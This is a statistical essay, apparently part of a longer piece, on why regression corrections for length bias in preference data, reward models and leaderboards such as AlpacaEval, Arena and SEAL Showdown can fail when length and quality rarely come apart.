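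If we used the lawyers' own choices as the quality measure, roughly 500 comparisons would count as discordant instead of 11, because the lawyers chose the shorter document about a third of the time. Similarly, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of comparisons in a widely used dataset from Anthropic. But the choice is the outcome that length and quality are supposed to explain, so it cannot also measure quality, and we can't conclude that the other 42% contain long responses of low quality.

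Yang and colleagues think length and quality may be inherently linked in legal work, because good lawyers consider edge cases, reason carefully about ambiguity and attend to detail, all of which may take more words. If they are right, the absence of short, excellent documents is a structural positivity violation, at least below some length.

But Yang and colleagues' template probably strengthened the link between length and quality. Completeness, analytical depth and nuance all need space, but a document can be precise or willing to take a position without being long. The template raised all six qualities together, so no document was meant to be precise and decisive but incomplete. Yang and colleagues did generate documents with mixed levels of these qualities for a separate test. GPT-5.4 preferred those with the higher average level 58% of the time, but no lawyers judged them.

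Long, weaker documents are possible, since the team later had a model write some for a follow-up experiment with the lawyers. The shortage of discordant comparisons is therefore a sampling violation, even if nobody could write an excellent memo in 200 words.

For a random violation, Hernán and Robins fill the gap with a model fitted to similar people. This is fairly safe for the women aged 66 because the dataset includes women on either side of the gap, who quit at 65 and at 69. In almost all the legal comparisons, the better document is the longer one, so there is almost no data for a model to use in predicting how a longer but weaker document would fare.

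## What regression adjustment does when the comparisons are missing

Regression is the usual way to hold quality fixed when too few comparisons match on it. An analyst models the rater's choice as a function of the length gap and the quality gap, then takes the coefficient on length as the effect of length at fixed quality. Some leaderboards correct for length this way. The software will usually return a coefficient even if the longer response is almost always the better one, but that coefficient then depends on a few unusual comparisons, or on choices the analyst may not know they have made.

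### An estimate that rests on ten comparisons

Suppose ten of the 1,000 earlier comparisons were discordant. In the other 990, the longer response is still 200 words longer and one rubric point better, and wins 693 times, or 70%. In the ten discordant ones, the longer response is 200 words longer but one point worse, and wins four times.

If we always put the longer response first, a simple model is:

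log-odds that the longer response wins = β + γ·s

Here s is +1 when the longer response is better and −1 when it is worse. The extra 200 words add β, and a rubric point adds γ. The model has two unknowns and the data supply two win rates, so it fits both exactly:

β + γ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

β − γ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

This gives β = 0.22 and γ = 0.63. At equal quality, s is 0 and the log-odds are β, so the longer response should win 55.5% of the time.

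The estimate is very imprecise. The variance of an observed log-odds is roughly 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the win rate. This is 0.005 for the 990 ordinary comparisons and 0.417 for the ten discordant ones. Since β is half the sum of the two log-odds, its variance is a quarter of the sum of their variances, or about 0.105, and its standard error is 0.32. The 95% interval for the win rate at equal quality is roughly 40% to 70%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the ten discordant comparisons, so collecting another 98,010 ordinary ones would not noticeably narrow the interval.

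The estimate also moves a long way if a few of those ten choices change:

| Wins for the longer response in the ten discordant comparisons | Estimated win rate at equal quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 55.5% |
| 6 | 65% |

By contrast, two more wins among the other 990 would raise the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Results as far apart as those in the table are common in samples of ten. If the longer response has a 40% chance of winning each discordant comparison, about a third of such samples will contain at most two wins or at least six.

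The ten comparisons may not be discordant. If the rubric scorer misorders the two responses 1% of the time, we would expect about ten in 1,000 comparisons to appear discordant by mistake. The regression's main evidence about length would then be scoring errors.

If the longer response had lost all ten, the log-odds for that group would be minus infinity and the model would have no finite solution. If there were no discordant comparisons, s would always be +1 and the data would determine only that β + γ = 0.85, as before.

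### Where the weight falls

A linear regression makes it easier to see how much each comparison contributes. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, we can get the coefficient on length in two steps. We first predict the length gap from the quality gap and keep the leftover, which is the part of the length gap that the prediction misses. We then regress the outcome on the leftover. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, use the theorem to write the coefficient as a weighted sum of the outcomes, in which each observation's weight is proportional to its leftover.

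In the example, the length gap is 1 in units of 200 words. The best prediction of this gap from quality is 0.98·s. The residual is 0.02 when the longer response is better and 1.98 when it is worse, so each discordant comparison gets 99 times the weight of an ordinary one. There are 99 times as many ordinary comparisons, so the two groups have equal total weight. The estimate is therefore halfway between their win rates of 70% and 40%, or 55%, which is close to the 55.5% from the log-odds model.

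Aronow and Samii (2016), in *Does Regression Produce Representative Estimates of Causal Effects?*, use a different measure, which shows where the information about length comes from. In their summary of the paper, *Effect estimates are almost always “local.” So what?* (2015), they explain that an observation's expected weight is the variance of the treatment given the controls. For a single comparison, the squared leftover estimates this variance. The squares add up to 39.2 for the ten discordant comparisons and 0.4 for the other 990, so the ten carry 99% of the weight, meaning they contain nearly all the variation in length that quality does not predict.

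Aronow and Samii call the reweighted data the effective sample, and warn that it may look nothing like the population the researcher sampled. Here it consists almost entirely of cases in which a model wrote more and did worse, perhaps because it misread the prompt or got stuck repeating itself. Raters may react to length differently in these cases. Aronow and Samii also offer ways to reweight the data back towards the whole population, but a World Bank commentary on their work points out that these methods essentially require that the controls never fully determine the treatment.

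Hazlett and Shinkre argue that the weights result from using the wrong model. If the effect of length is the same everywhere, it doesn't matter which comparisons supply the estimate. If the effect varies, they recommend a model that lets it vary, for instance one with an interaction between the treatment and the controls. That requires enough kinds of comparison to estimate the extra terms. Here there are only two win rates and the model already has two unknowns, so the data can't also identify an interaction.

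The variance inflation factor measures the loss of precision. It is the number by which correlation with the other variables multiplies the variance of a coefficient:

variance inflation = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in length that the other variables predict. If quality is the only other variable, R² is the square of the correlation between length and quality.

| Correlation between length and quality | Variance multiplied by | Interval widened by a factor of |
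|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

The correlation between length and quality in the example is 0.98. If 500 of the 1,000 comparisons had been discordant, with the same two win rates, the interval at equal quality would have been about 52% to 59% instead of 40% to 70%. The legal dataset of Yang and colleagues has about 11 discordant comparisons out of 1,530. Its correlation between which document is longer and which is better is about 0.986, which makes the variance of the estimate about 35 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

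*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) reports a variance inflation factor of around 10,000 for average atomic radius in a dataset on superconductors, because the other properties predict it almost perfectly. It also notes that the variance can grow without limit even in a large dataset. At a correlation of 0.98, 25 times as much data would compensate, but at exactly 1 the factor is infinite and no amount of data would be enough.

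### When length and quality always move together

Most software still prints an answer when there are no discordant comparisons. In the example of 1,000 such comparisons, where length and quality must share the total of 0.85, the software often drops one of the two variables. R, for example, generally keeps whichever the analyst listed first. The remaining variable then gets the whole 0.85. If that variable is length, the output implies that the longer of two equally good responses wins 70% of the time, with an interval of 67% to 73%. The interval is narrow because the total is well estimated, but nothing in the data supports giving that total to length.

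Another approach is ridge regression, which analysts often use to stabilise estimates when variables are correlated. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. With exact collinearity, even a tiny penalty produces a unique answer, because it selects the split with the smallest sum of squares. If both variables have the same spread, that split is even. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* gives the general rule that k identical variables each receive 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone. Length and quality would then contribute 0.42 each, and the longer of two equally good responses would win 60% of the time.

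But the split between length and quality depends on the units. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that ridge regression gives different results when the analyst rescales a variable. Suppose we count length in sentences of 20 words, so that the length gap is ten sentences and the quality gap is one point. A contribution of 0.1 then needs a coefficient of 0.01 on length but 0.1 on quality. Ridge regression penalizes the smaller coefficient less, so it favors length. Each variable's share is proportional to the square of its gap, so length gets 100/101, or 99%. If we count length in thousands of words instead, the length gap is 0.2 and length gets only 4%.

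| What the analyst does | Length's share of the 0.85 | Win rate of the longer response at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Drops length | 0% | 50% |
| Drops quality | 100% | 70% |
| Ridge, both variables standardised | 50% | 60% |
| Ridge, length in sentences | 99% | 70% |
| Ridge, length in thousands of words | 4% | 51% |
| Ridge, standardised, with two quality scores that always agree | 33% | 57% |

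All six fit the recorded choices equally well, apart from a negligible loss from the small penalty. Standardising the variables first is conventional, but *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) says there is no consensus on it, and that standardising a variable is equivalent to multiplying its penalty by its variance. The paper proposes using the data to set the penalties for variables with different variances. This improved prediction in a study with 40,000 molecular probes, but it cannot help here, because every split predicts the recorded choices equally well.

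*Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes an interpretation of the ridge penalty from a 1970 paper by Marquardt. In a linear model, ridge regression gives the same result as ordinary regression on a dataset with added fictitious observations, whose predictors are uncorrelated and whose outcomes are all zero. In preference data, one of these would be a comparison between equally good responses of different lengths in which the longer one has no advantage. The penalty therefore adds the kind of comparison that was missing from the data, but no rater ever judged it.

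The lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, does no better. If both variables are standardised, every way of dividing the effect between them without a negative share has the same penalty, so the lasso has no unique solution. If length has the larger spread, the lasso assigns the whole effect to length. Even when variables are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the lasso can select among them almost at random. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* suggests this as one reason the lasso predicted worse than ridge regression in simulations with correlations of 0.8.

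A reward model doesn't take length and quality as separate inputs, but its training can still favor one over the other in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains a simple reward with one coefficient for each, starting both at zero and adjusting them in small steps. Each step changes a coefficient in proportion to its variable. When length is measured in sentences, its coefficient always moves ten times as far as the one on quality, so length ends up with the same 99% share without any penalty. In a large network, the relevant scales are internal, and nobody chooses them directly.

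### No comparison is at equal quality

Putting the ten discordant comparisons back makes the solution unique again, but the estimate still relies on the assumption that log-odds are linear in s. We want the win rate at s = 0, and every comparison has s = +1 or s = −1, so the model interpolates between them.

Raters might instead go by quality whenever they notice a difference and use length only to break ties. The better response would then win 70% of the time whether it was longer or shorter, so the longer one would win about three of the ten discordant comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from four. But the longer response might win 80% of the comparisons between equally good responses. The regression would miss this because the data contain no such comparisons.

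Even if every response has a fixed score, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a single estimate of the length effect may average two different effects. Suppose each response is either good or weak, and either long or short. In the 990 comparisons, a long, good response scores 0.85 higher than a short, weak one. In the ten, a long, weak response scores 0.41 lower than a short, good one. The effect of length among good responses and its effect among weak ones must therefore add up to 0.44. Their average is 0.22, which is the regression's estimate, but the two effects could be +0.82 and −0.38. The longer response would then win 69% of the time when both are good and 41% when both are weak. Raters who forgive padding only in detailed answers would produce this pattern.

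Here s = 0 at least lies between the values in the data. Estimating between observed values is interpolation, and estimating beyond them is extrapolation, which is usually riskier. If the longer response is always better, by varying amounts, equal quality lies beyond the edge of the data. Suppose it is always 200 words longer and one, two or three points better, and that these two models describe how raters choose:

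- The 200 words add 0.55 to the log-odds, and each point of quality adds 0.15.
- The 200 words add nothing. The first point of quality adds 0.70, and each further point adds 0.15.

| Points by which the longer response is better | Win rate, first model | Win rate, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0 (never observed) | 63% | 50% |

An analyst would probably fit the first model, since it is a straight line. With 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over the three gaps, it estimates the win rate at equal quality as 63%, with an interval of about 55% to 71%. With 100,000 comparisons, the interval would shrink to about 63% to 64%. The second model fits just as well at either sample size, and its estimate of 50% is outside both intervals.

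The confidence interval is calculated correctly, but it measures only how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample if log-odds follow a straight line. It doesn't include the uncertainty about whether they do. King and Zeng (2006) make this point about predictions far from the data in general in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. An analyst assumes a straight line holds everywhere but can check it only near the observations. For the same reason, they argue that searching for a better-fitting model is futile. How well models fit at one, two and three points doesn't show which model is right at zero.

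King and Zeng also prove that the possible difference between two models' predictions grows with distance. If two models make the same prediction at some point in the data, and each has a limit on how much its prediction can change per unit, then at a distance d from that point their predictions can differ by at most d times the sum of the two limits. In the table, the first model changes by 0.15 per point of quality and the second by up to 0.70, so one point beyond the data they can differ by at most 0.85 in log-odds. They actually differ by 0.55. The bound is useful only if the analyst can say how steep the true relationship might be, which can't be learned from these data.

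Extrapolation can also produce negative weights. If we fit a straight line to the three log-odds, giving each gap equal weight, the estimate at zero is 4/3 of the log-odds at one point, plus 1/3 of those at two points, minus 2/3 of those at three. The estimated effect of length therefore shrinks as the longer response wins more often when it is three points better. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, derive exact formulas for weights of this kind and show that they can be negative. The estimate can then fall outside the range of the observed outcomes, as 63% does here. The absence of negative weights doesn't show that overlap is good, however. Hazlett and Shinkre note that the weights can all be positive even where overlap is poor, as they are in the example with ten discordant comparisons.

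In *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression*, Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2023) use a simulated study to show that a single observation can reverse the sign of an estimate. They estimate an insurance plan's effect on health spending for 100 people who enrolled and 200 who did not. Regression estimated that the plan increased spending by $147, contrary to what researchers know about such plans, and a more flexible regression estimated an increase of $309. Both regressions gave a large negative weight to one person who did not enroll and had an income of $264,000. A method that allows no negative weights gave this person zero weight and estimated that the plan reduced spending by $967. Two kinds of matching estimated reductions of $1,124 and $999.

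Some methods for training language models fill gaps in the same way. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for the Reddit community that each comparison came from, since communities differ in what they ask and what they upvote. Its formula averages over all 18 communities, so it requires an estimate of how each pair of answers would have fared in every one. The method inserts a community's name into the prompt and has the model score the answers as if they had appeared there. An answer written for a forum of academics has no votes from a forum on anthropology, so the model must infer that preference from what it has learned about the two forums.

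### Could the model be right?

Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta say that extrapolation does no harm in large samples when the model is correct. In the example with gaps of one, two and three points, if each point of quality adds the same amount, then the effect of 200 words is 0.55, and regression will estimate it accurately with a large enough sample. But when the model is wrong, they say, the problem can remain however large the sample is.

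Sambanis and Michaelides made a version of this reply to King and Zeng, whose tests for extrapolation they thought were too strict. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that someone who knows the right functional form, and knows that it still holds at the point of interest, doesn't need these tests. They think researchers are almost never in that position. They also defend their tests for becoming stricter as the treatment and the controls become more correlated, because the effect of changing one variable while holding the other constant is harder to infer when the two usually move together.

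I see little reason to think that preference log-odds are linear in quality. People use a straight line because it is convenient, and rubric points are an arbitrary scale. Raters may not care as much about the step from 1 to 2 as about the step from 4 to 5. One could test this by comparing responses of the same length but different quality, but the data contain no such comparisons.

King and Zeng end with Mark Twain's calculation that, since the lower Mississippi had been getting shorter by 1.3 miles a year, it must have been over 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier. This is obviously absurd because we know roughly how long rivers are. But we don't know how often the longer of two equally good responses should win, so both 50% and 63% look reasonable.

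The reply also fails completely when length and quality are exactly collinear, since the three scoring rules from earlier are all straight lines.

### Rewards trained to ignore length

Developers who worry about length bias often try to remove it without estimating it, for example by training a reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with length. This also divides the credit between length and quality. Because the better responses are longer, forcing the correlation to zero removes some of the credit for quality along with the effect of length.

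In the example with ten discordant comparisons, suppose the reward adds a to the score of the longer response and b to the score of the better one, and we require the difference in reward to be uncorrelated with which response is longer. The correlation between longer and better is 0.98, so a must equal −0.98b. The best fit to the choices is then b = 0.69 and a = −0.68. When the longer response is also better, the two terms almost cancel, and the reward gives it a 50.3% chance of winning, although it won 70% of those comparisons. At equal quality, the reward gives the longer response only a 34% chance, compared with 55.5% under ordinary regression. With no discordant comparisons, the only reward that met the requirement would give both responses the same score every time.

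Balancing the dataset has a similar effect. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at each size of length gap. In the example, the longer response won 697 times and the shorter one 303 times, so we would discard 394 of the 697 at random. Refitting the regression to the rest leaves the quality coefficient at 0.63 but lowers the length coefficient from 0.22 to −0.61. Under the new fit, the longer of two equally good responses wins 35% of the time.

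Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the drawbacks of these methods on a dataset of answers to open-ended questions. They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on balanced data and with Odin, a method that splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and discards the length part. They also tested their own method, which adds some of the length part back depending on the prompt.

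| Reward model | Agreement with raters | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when raters chose the longer response | Errors when raters chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Removing the correlation more than doubled the errors on comparisons in which raters chose the longer response. These outnumbered the comparisons in which raters chose the shorter one, so overall agreement fell. Bu and colleagues conclude that earlier methods suppress length even where people legitimately want it. They call these comparisons "length-sensitive", but they sorted them only by which response won, so the raters may have wanted the content and not the length. Any reward that relies less on length will tend to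 do worse when the longer response won and better when the shorter one did, whatever the raters' reasons were.

Their own method recovers some of the lost agreement by learning which prompts call for length. But it learns this from the same choices, so it has no more information than the other methods about what raters would choose at equal quality. It also didn't always beat the ordinary reward model. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, it agreed with raters 63.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model.

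Lamparth and colleagues analyse a related method, in which the developer estimates how strongly the reward depends on length and subtracts the length-dependent part. They stress that this removes a statistical association, not a causal effect. Their theory also assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others, because otherwise the part to subtract would not be uniquely defined.

They also tested the simplest remedy by training a small Llama model with a fixed amount of reward subtracted for every 100 tokens (word fragments). The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence in them and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The same training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

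## Length-controlled leaderboards as a test of the adjustment

Several public leaderboards correct for length with a regression of this kind. These leaderboards show how the method performs in practice, because their operators publish the formulas and anyone can prompt a ranked model for longer or shorter answers.

### AlpacaEval's correction

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that compares a language model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Both models answer the same 805 instructions, a judge model gives the probability that each answer beats the baseline's, and the average is the model's win rate. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. The judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. When GPT-4 Turbo was itself tested, telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50%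 to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to remove this advantage. They ask what a model's win rate would be if its outputs had the same length as the baseline's. In the notation from earlier, this is the win rate at L = 0, with the model's identity as the quality measure. They model the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as:

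(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(length gap / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty matter more for some models than for others. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length gap across instructions, and φ_m is how much length helps model m. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards 1 for large positive gaps and −1 for large negative ones, so extra length counts for less as the gap grows.

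After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length gap to zero, which removes the length term, and average the resulting win probabilities over the instructions. Suppose that in a typical comparison, strength adds 0.50 to a model's log-odds of winning and length adds 0.35. The model wins 70% of the time, and its length-controlled win rate is 62%.

All models share the same instruction difficulties, but Dubois and colleagues fit the other terms separately for each model so that adding a new model never changes the published scores. As a result, no other model's answers help to estimate φ_m. For there to be overlap, some of each model's own answers must be about as long as the baseline's.

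### A model that always writes more

Suppose half of a model's answers are 500 characters longer than the baseline's and the other half are 1,500 characters longer. The standard deviation of the gap is 500, so the gaps are one and three standard deviations, and the tanh term is 0.76 for the first half and 0.995 for the second. The length-controlled score is computed from the log-odds where the term is 0. The distance from 0.76 to 0 is about 3.3 times the distance from 0.76 to 0.995, so extrapolating to 0 multiplies any difference in log-odds between the two halves by about 3.3.

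If we leave out the instruction term, the formula fits the two win rates exactly, and so does a straight line in length:

| Win rate when 500 characters longer | Win rate when 1,500 characters longer | Estimate at equal length, tanh | Estimate at equal length, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 66% | 61% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 62% | 53% | 59% |
| 60% | 64% | 46% | 58% |

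Changing one observed win rate by two percentage points moves the tanh estimate by six or seven points. With about 400 answers in each half and a judge that returned only wins and losses, the estimate of 53% would have a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 77%. Even with a much larger set of instructions, whether the estimate is 53% or 59% would depend on the shape of the curve.

Real lengths are more spread out than this. If the gaps followed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, about 18 of the 805 answers would be shorter than the baseline's, and the estimate would depend on them much as the earlier regression depended on its ten discordant comparisons. The estimate would be worse for a model with a more consistent length gap. If the gap still averaged 1,000 characters but had a standard deviation of only 200, tanh would be above 0.99 for almost every answer. The length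 term would then be a constant, and no fit could separate φ_m from the model's strength.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* and name positivity as the relevant condition. They point out that AlpacaEval never checks whether a model has produced both long and short responses. If a model always writes more than the baseline, they say, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length.

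They suspected that one of their own scores was wrong for this reason. They had trained Llama 3 8B to imitate answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, which lengthened its outputs by an average of 1,883 characters and raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 6.99 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, the model gained an average of only 0.5 points on one version and 2.7 on another. A different training method did better on both versions and lengthened the answers by only 520 characters, but it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by less, 5.08 points.

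This suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The two benchmarks measure different skills, and the 1,883 characters measure growth over the original Llama model, whereas positivity depends on the length gap from GPT-4 Turbo. Greater length also did not reliably produce higher scores in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments. Another of their models lost 22 points even though its answers grew by 12,669 characters. They left a fuller study to others, but suggested prompting a model for shorter or longer answers whenever its ordinary ones fail the positivity condition.

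### The truncation test

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a developer could exploit the correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which length control without any safeguard raised to 25.9%.

Length and quality rise together in the doctored answers, as they did in the earlier diagonal line. Every short answer is terrible and every answer of normal length is good, so the regression can attribute the failures to shortness. It then predicts how the short answers would have performed at normal length, based only on the few answers that were good enough to keep.

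The trick would not have helped the developer in this case, because the ordinary versions of GPT-4 on the same leaderboard had higher length-controlled win rates, from 30% to 38%. But the test does show that the formula can give substantial credit for answers that were never written.

To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ_m, which lowered the doctored score from 25.9% to 12.2%. They explain that the penalty makes the fit attribute poor performance to the model first, and only whatever remains to length. That order is right for truncated answers, but we know this only because we know the answers were truncated deliberately. The judge's verdicts are equally consistent with a good model whose short answers the judge penalizes heavily.

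The same rule favours wordy models. Suppose a model's answers are so consistently longer that the tanh term is always 1, and it wins 70% of the time. The verdicts determine only that its strength and φ_m add up to 0.85. If the penalty falls on φ_m alone, the fit sets φ_m to nearly zero and attributes the 0.85 to the model's strength. Its length-controlled win rate is then 70%, the same as its raw one, even if the judge liked nothing about its answers except their length. As with ridge regression in the earlier examples, the split comes from the penalty rather than the data, and here it fails to correct the kind of win rate that length control was meant to correct.

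Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty had an imperceptible effect on undoctored models. This is some evidence for their adjustment, since it suggests that the lengths of ordinary models' answers varied enough to determine φ_m without the penalty, but it doesn't show that the tanh curve has the right shape near zero.

They also considered the length-balanced win rate, which avoids the curve by averaging a model's win rate over the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate over those where it wrote less. They rejected it because the estimate becomes unstable when either group is small, and because truncation could raise it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for their method. However, it has the advantage of returning no score when a model always writes more than the baseline, since one group is then empty. The regression still returns a score in that case.

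### What agreement with human voters shows

The main argument for length control is that it made AlpacaEval a better predictor of human votes. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), and found that length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Still, a developer who wants a cheap substitute for human votes has good reason to prefer the corrected score.

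Predicting Arena's ranking differs from estimating the effect of length, because Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length. If Arena's voters liked length a little and GPT-4 liked it a lot, the most predictive correction would remove only the difference between them. The score would still reflect the voters' preference for length, so it would not show how models compare at equal lengths.

A correlation across 38 models is also weak evidence about any one of them. If one model sat 13 places too high and the other 37 were in the right order, the correlation would still be 0.98. A few models with thin overlap could therefore have badly wrong scores while the correlation stayed high. The models that moved furthest are especially suspect. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places when the adjustment raised its win rate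 from 15.8% to 30.2%.

The experiment with verbosity prompts is more informative because it produced new answers at different lengths from the same models. If the prompts changed only length and the correction worked perfectly, each model would get the same length-controlled win rate under every prompt.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
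|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

Across all the models in the experiment, the correction reduced the spread between prompts from about 25% to 10% of each model's average. In log-odds, it almost eliminated the difference for Mixtral and removed about four-fifths of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but only about two-fifths for the older GPT-4 and for Claude 2.1.

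The remaining differences may arise because the correction underestimates the effect of length for these models, or because the prompts also changed the content. Although the concise prompt called for all the necessary information, a model told to be brief may still leave out something useful. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent check of what the answers contain.

### One length coefficient for all models

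In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With the formatting terms left out, the log-odds that model A beats model B are:

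β_A − β_B + γ · (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here the β terms are the models' scores. Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it relative. A 20-token difference gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, and 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

Arena estimates a single length coefficient, γ, from all models' comparisons, whereas AlpacaEval's φ_m is specific to each model. A model with no overlap can therefore be adjusted using a coefficient estimated from models that have some.

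Suppose a wordy model always writes 400 tokens and a terse one always writes 200, so the length feature is 1/3 in all their comparisons. If the wordy model wins 70% of the time, we learn only that the difference in their scores plus γ/3 is 0.85. Now suppose a third model sometimes writes 200 tokens and sometimes 400. Against the terse model, it wins 50% of the time with its short answers and 60% with its long ones. The extra 200 tokens therefore add 0.41 to its log-odds of winning. Subtracting this from 0.85 leaves 0.44 for the difference in scores between the wordy and terse models, so at equal length the wordy model should win 61% of the time.

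The correction is valid only if a given relative gap in length has the same effect whichever model wrote the answers. That could fail in at least two ways. The third model may write 400 tokens only when it has more to contribute, so the 0.41 is partly a reward for content. Or the wordy model may fill its extra 200 tokens with repetition that voters dislike. If that repetition actually has an effect of −0.20, the wordy model would win 74% of the time at equal length, and the correction has moved its score in the wrong direction. The comparisons between the wordy and terse models would look the same in every case.

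AlpacaEval lets length affect each model differently, so it needs overlap for every model. Arena assumes that length has the same effect for all models, which allows it to adjust scores for some models without overlap. Pooling the models is attractive in Arena because its set of comparisons is larger and more varied. The same data can be used to test the assumption by fitting separate coefficients for the models whose answers do vary in length.

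Arena has already found one case where pooling would go wrong. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers based on web searches than on ordinary chat. It switched the search leaderboard back to a plain Bradley–Terry ranking by default while it studied the difference. If the effect of length depends on the type of task, it may also depend on the model, though this case doesn't establish that.

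Pooling doesn't fix confounding either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, and that their analysis doesn't account for this. Their example is a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be good. Their correction lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. It may also have removed some of the credit models received for useful explanation.

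### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, built from side-by-side votes that people cast while using the company's chat application. As of September 2025, Scale AI also pooled its coefficients across models. It controlled for differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time. It did not scale the token difference by answer length, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a 40-token answer as in a 520-token one.

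In the raw data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the answer it was compared with won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Ties made up part of the remainder.

Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and Scale AI concludes that a bias for longer responses explains part of their popularity. That conclusion holds only if the pooling assumption is true for Gemini in particular and the extra length added no substance. A regression on token counts can't test the second condition.

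The other controls also change the result. With all three, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth instead of tenth. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second to seventh when Scale AI controlled only for loading time, but only to third with all three controls. Users seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with careful thought, but says unobserved confounders could also explain the preference. If slow answers are better because the model spent the time reasoning, controlling for loading time removes a real quality advantage from the model's score.

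### The randomised trials that Arena planned

Li and colleagues presented style control as a first step and said they looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial would assign answer length at random, so length would no longer depend on which model wrote the answer or how much content it had.

Arena's public record contains no randomised trial of length, though the company may have run one privately. When Arena added emoji and emotional tone to the controls in 2025, it described the analysis as still observational. In its April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises that the changelog records every change to the leaderboard's methods since July 2025. The changelog lists no such trial up to 26 October 2026, and neither do the research posts Arena published between November 2025 and mid-November 2026.

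Arena has kept the regression. In December 2025 it released the code behind its rankings as *Arena-Rank*, which includes the extended Bradley–Terry model that produces the style-controlled leaderboards. Its *FAQ* still described the same approach in 2026. In May 2026, it added terms to adjust for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the earlier part of the conversation.

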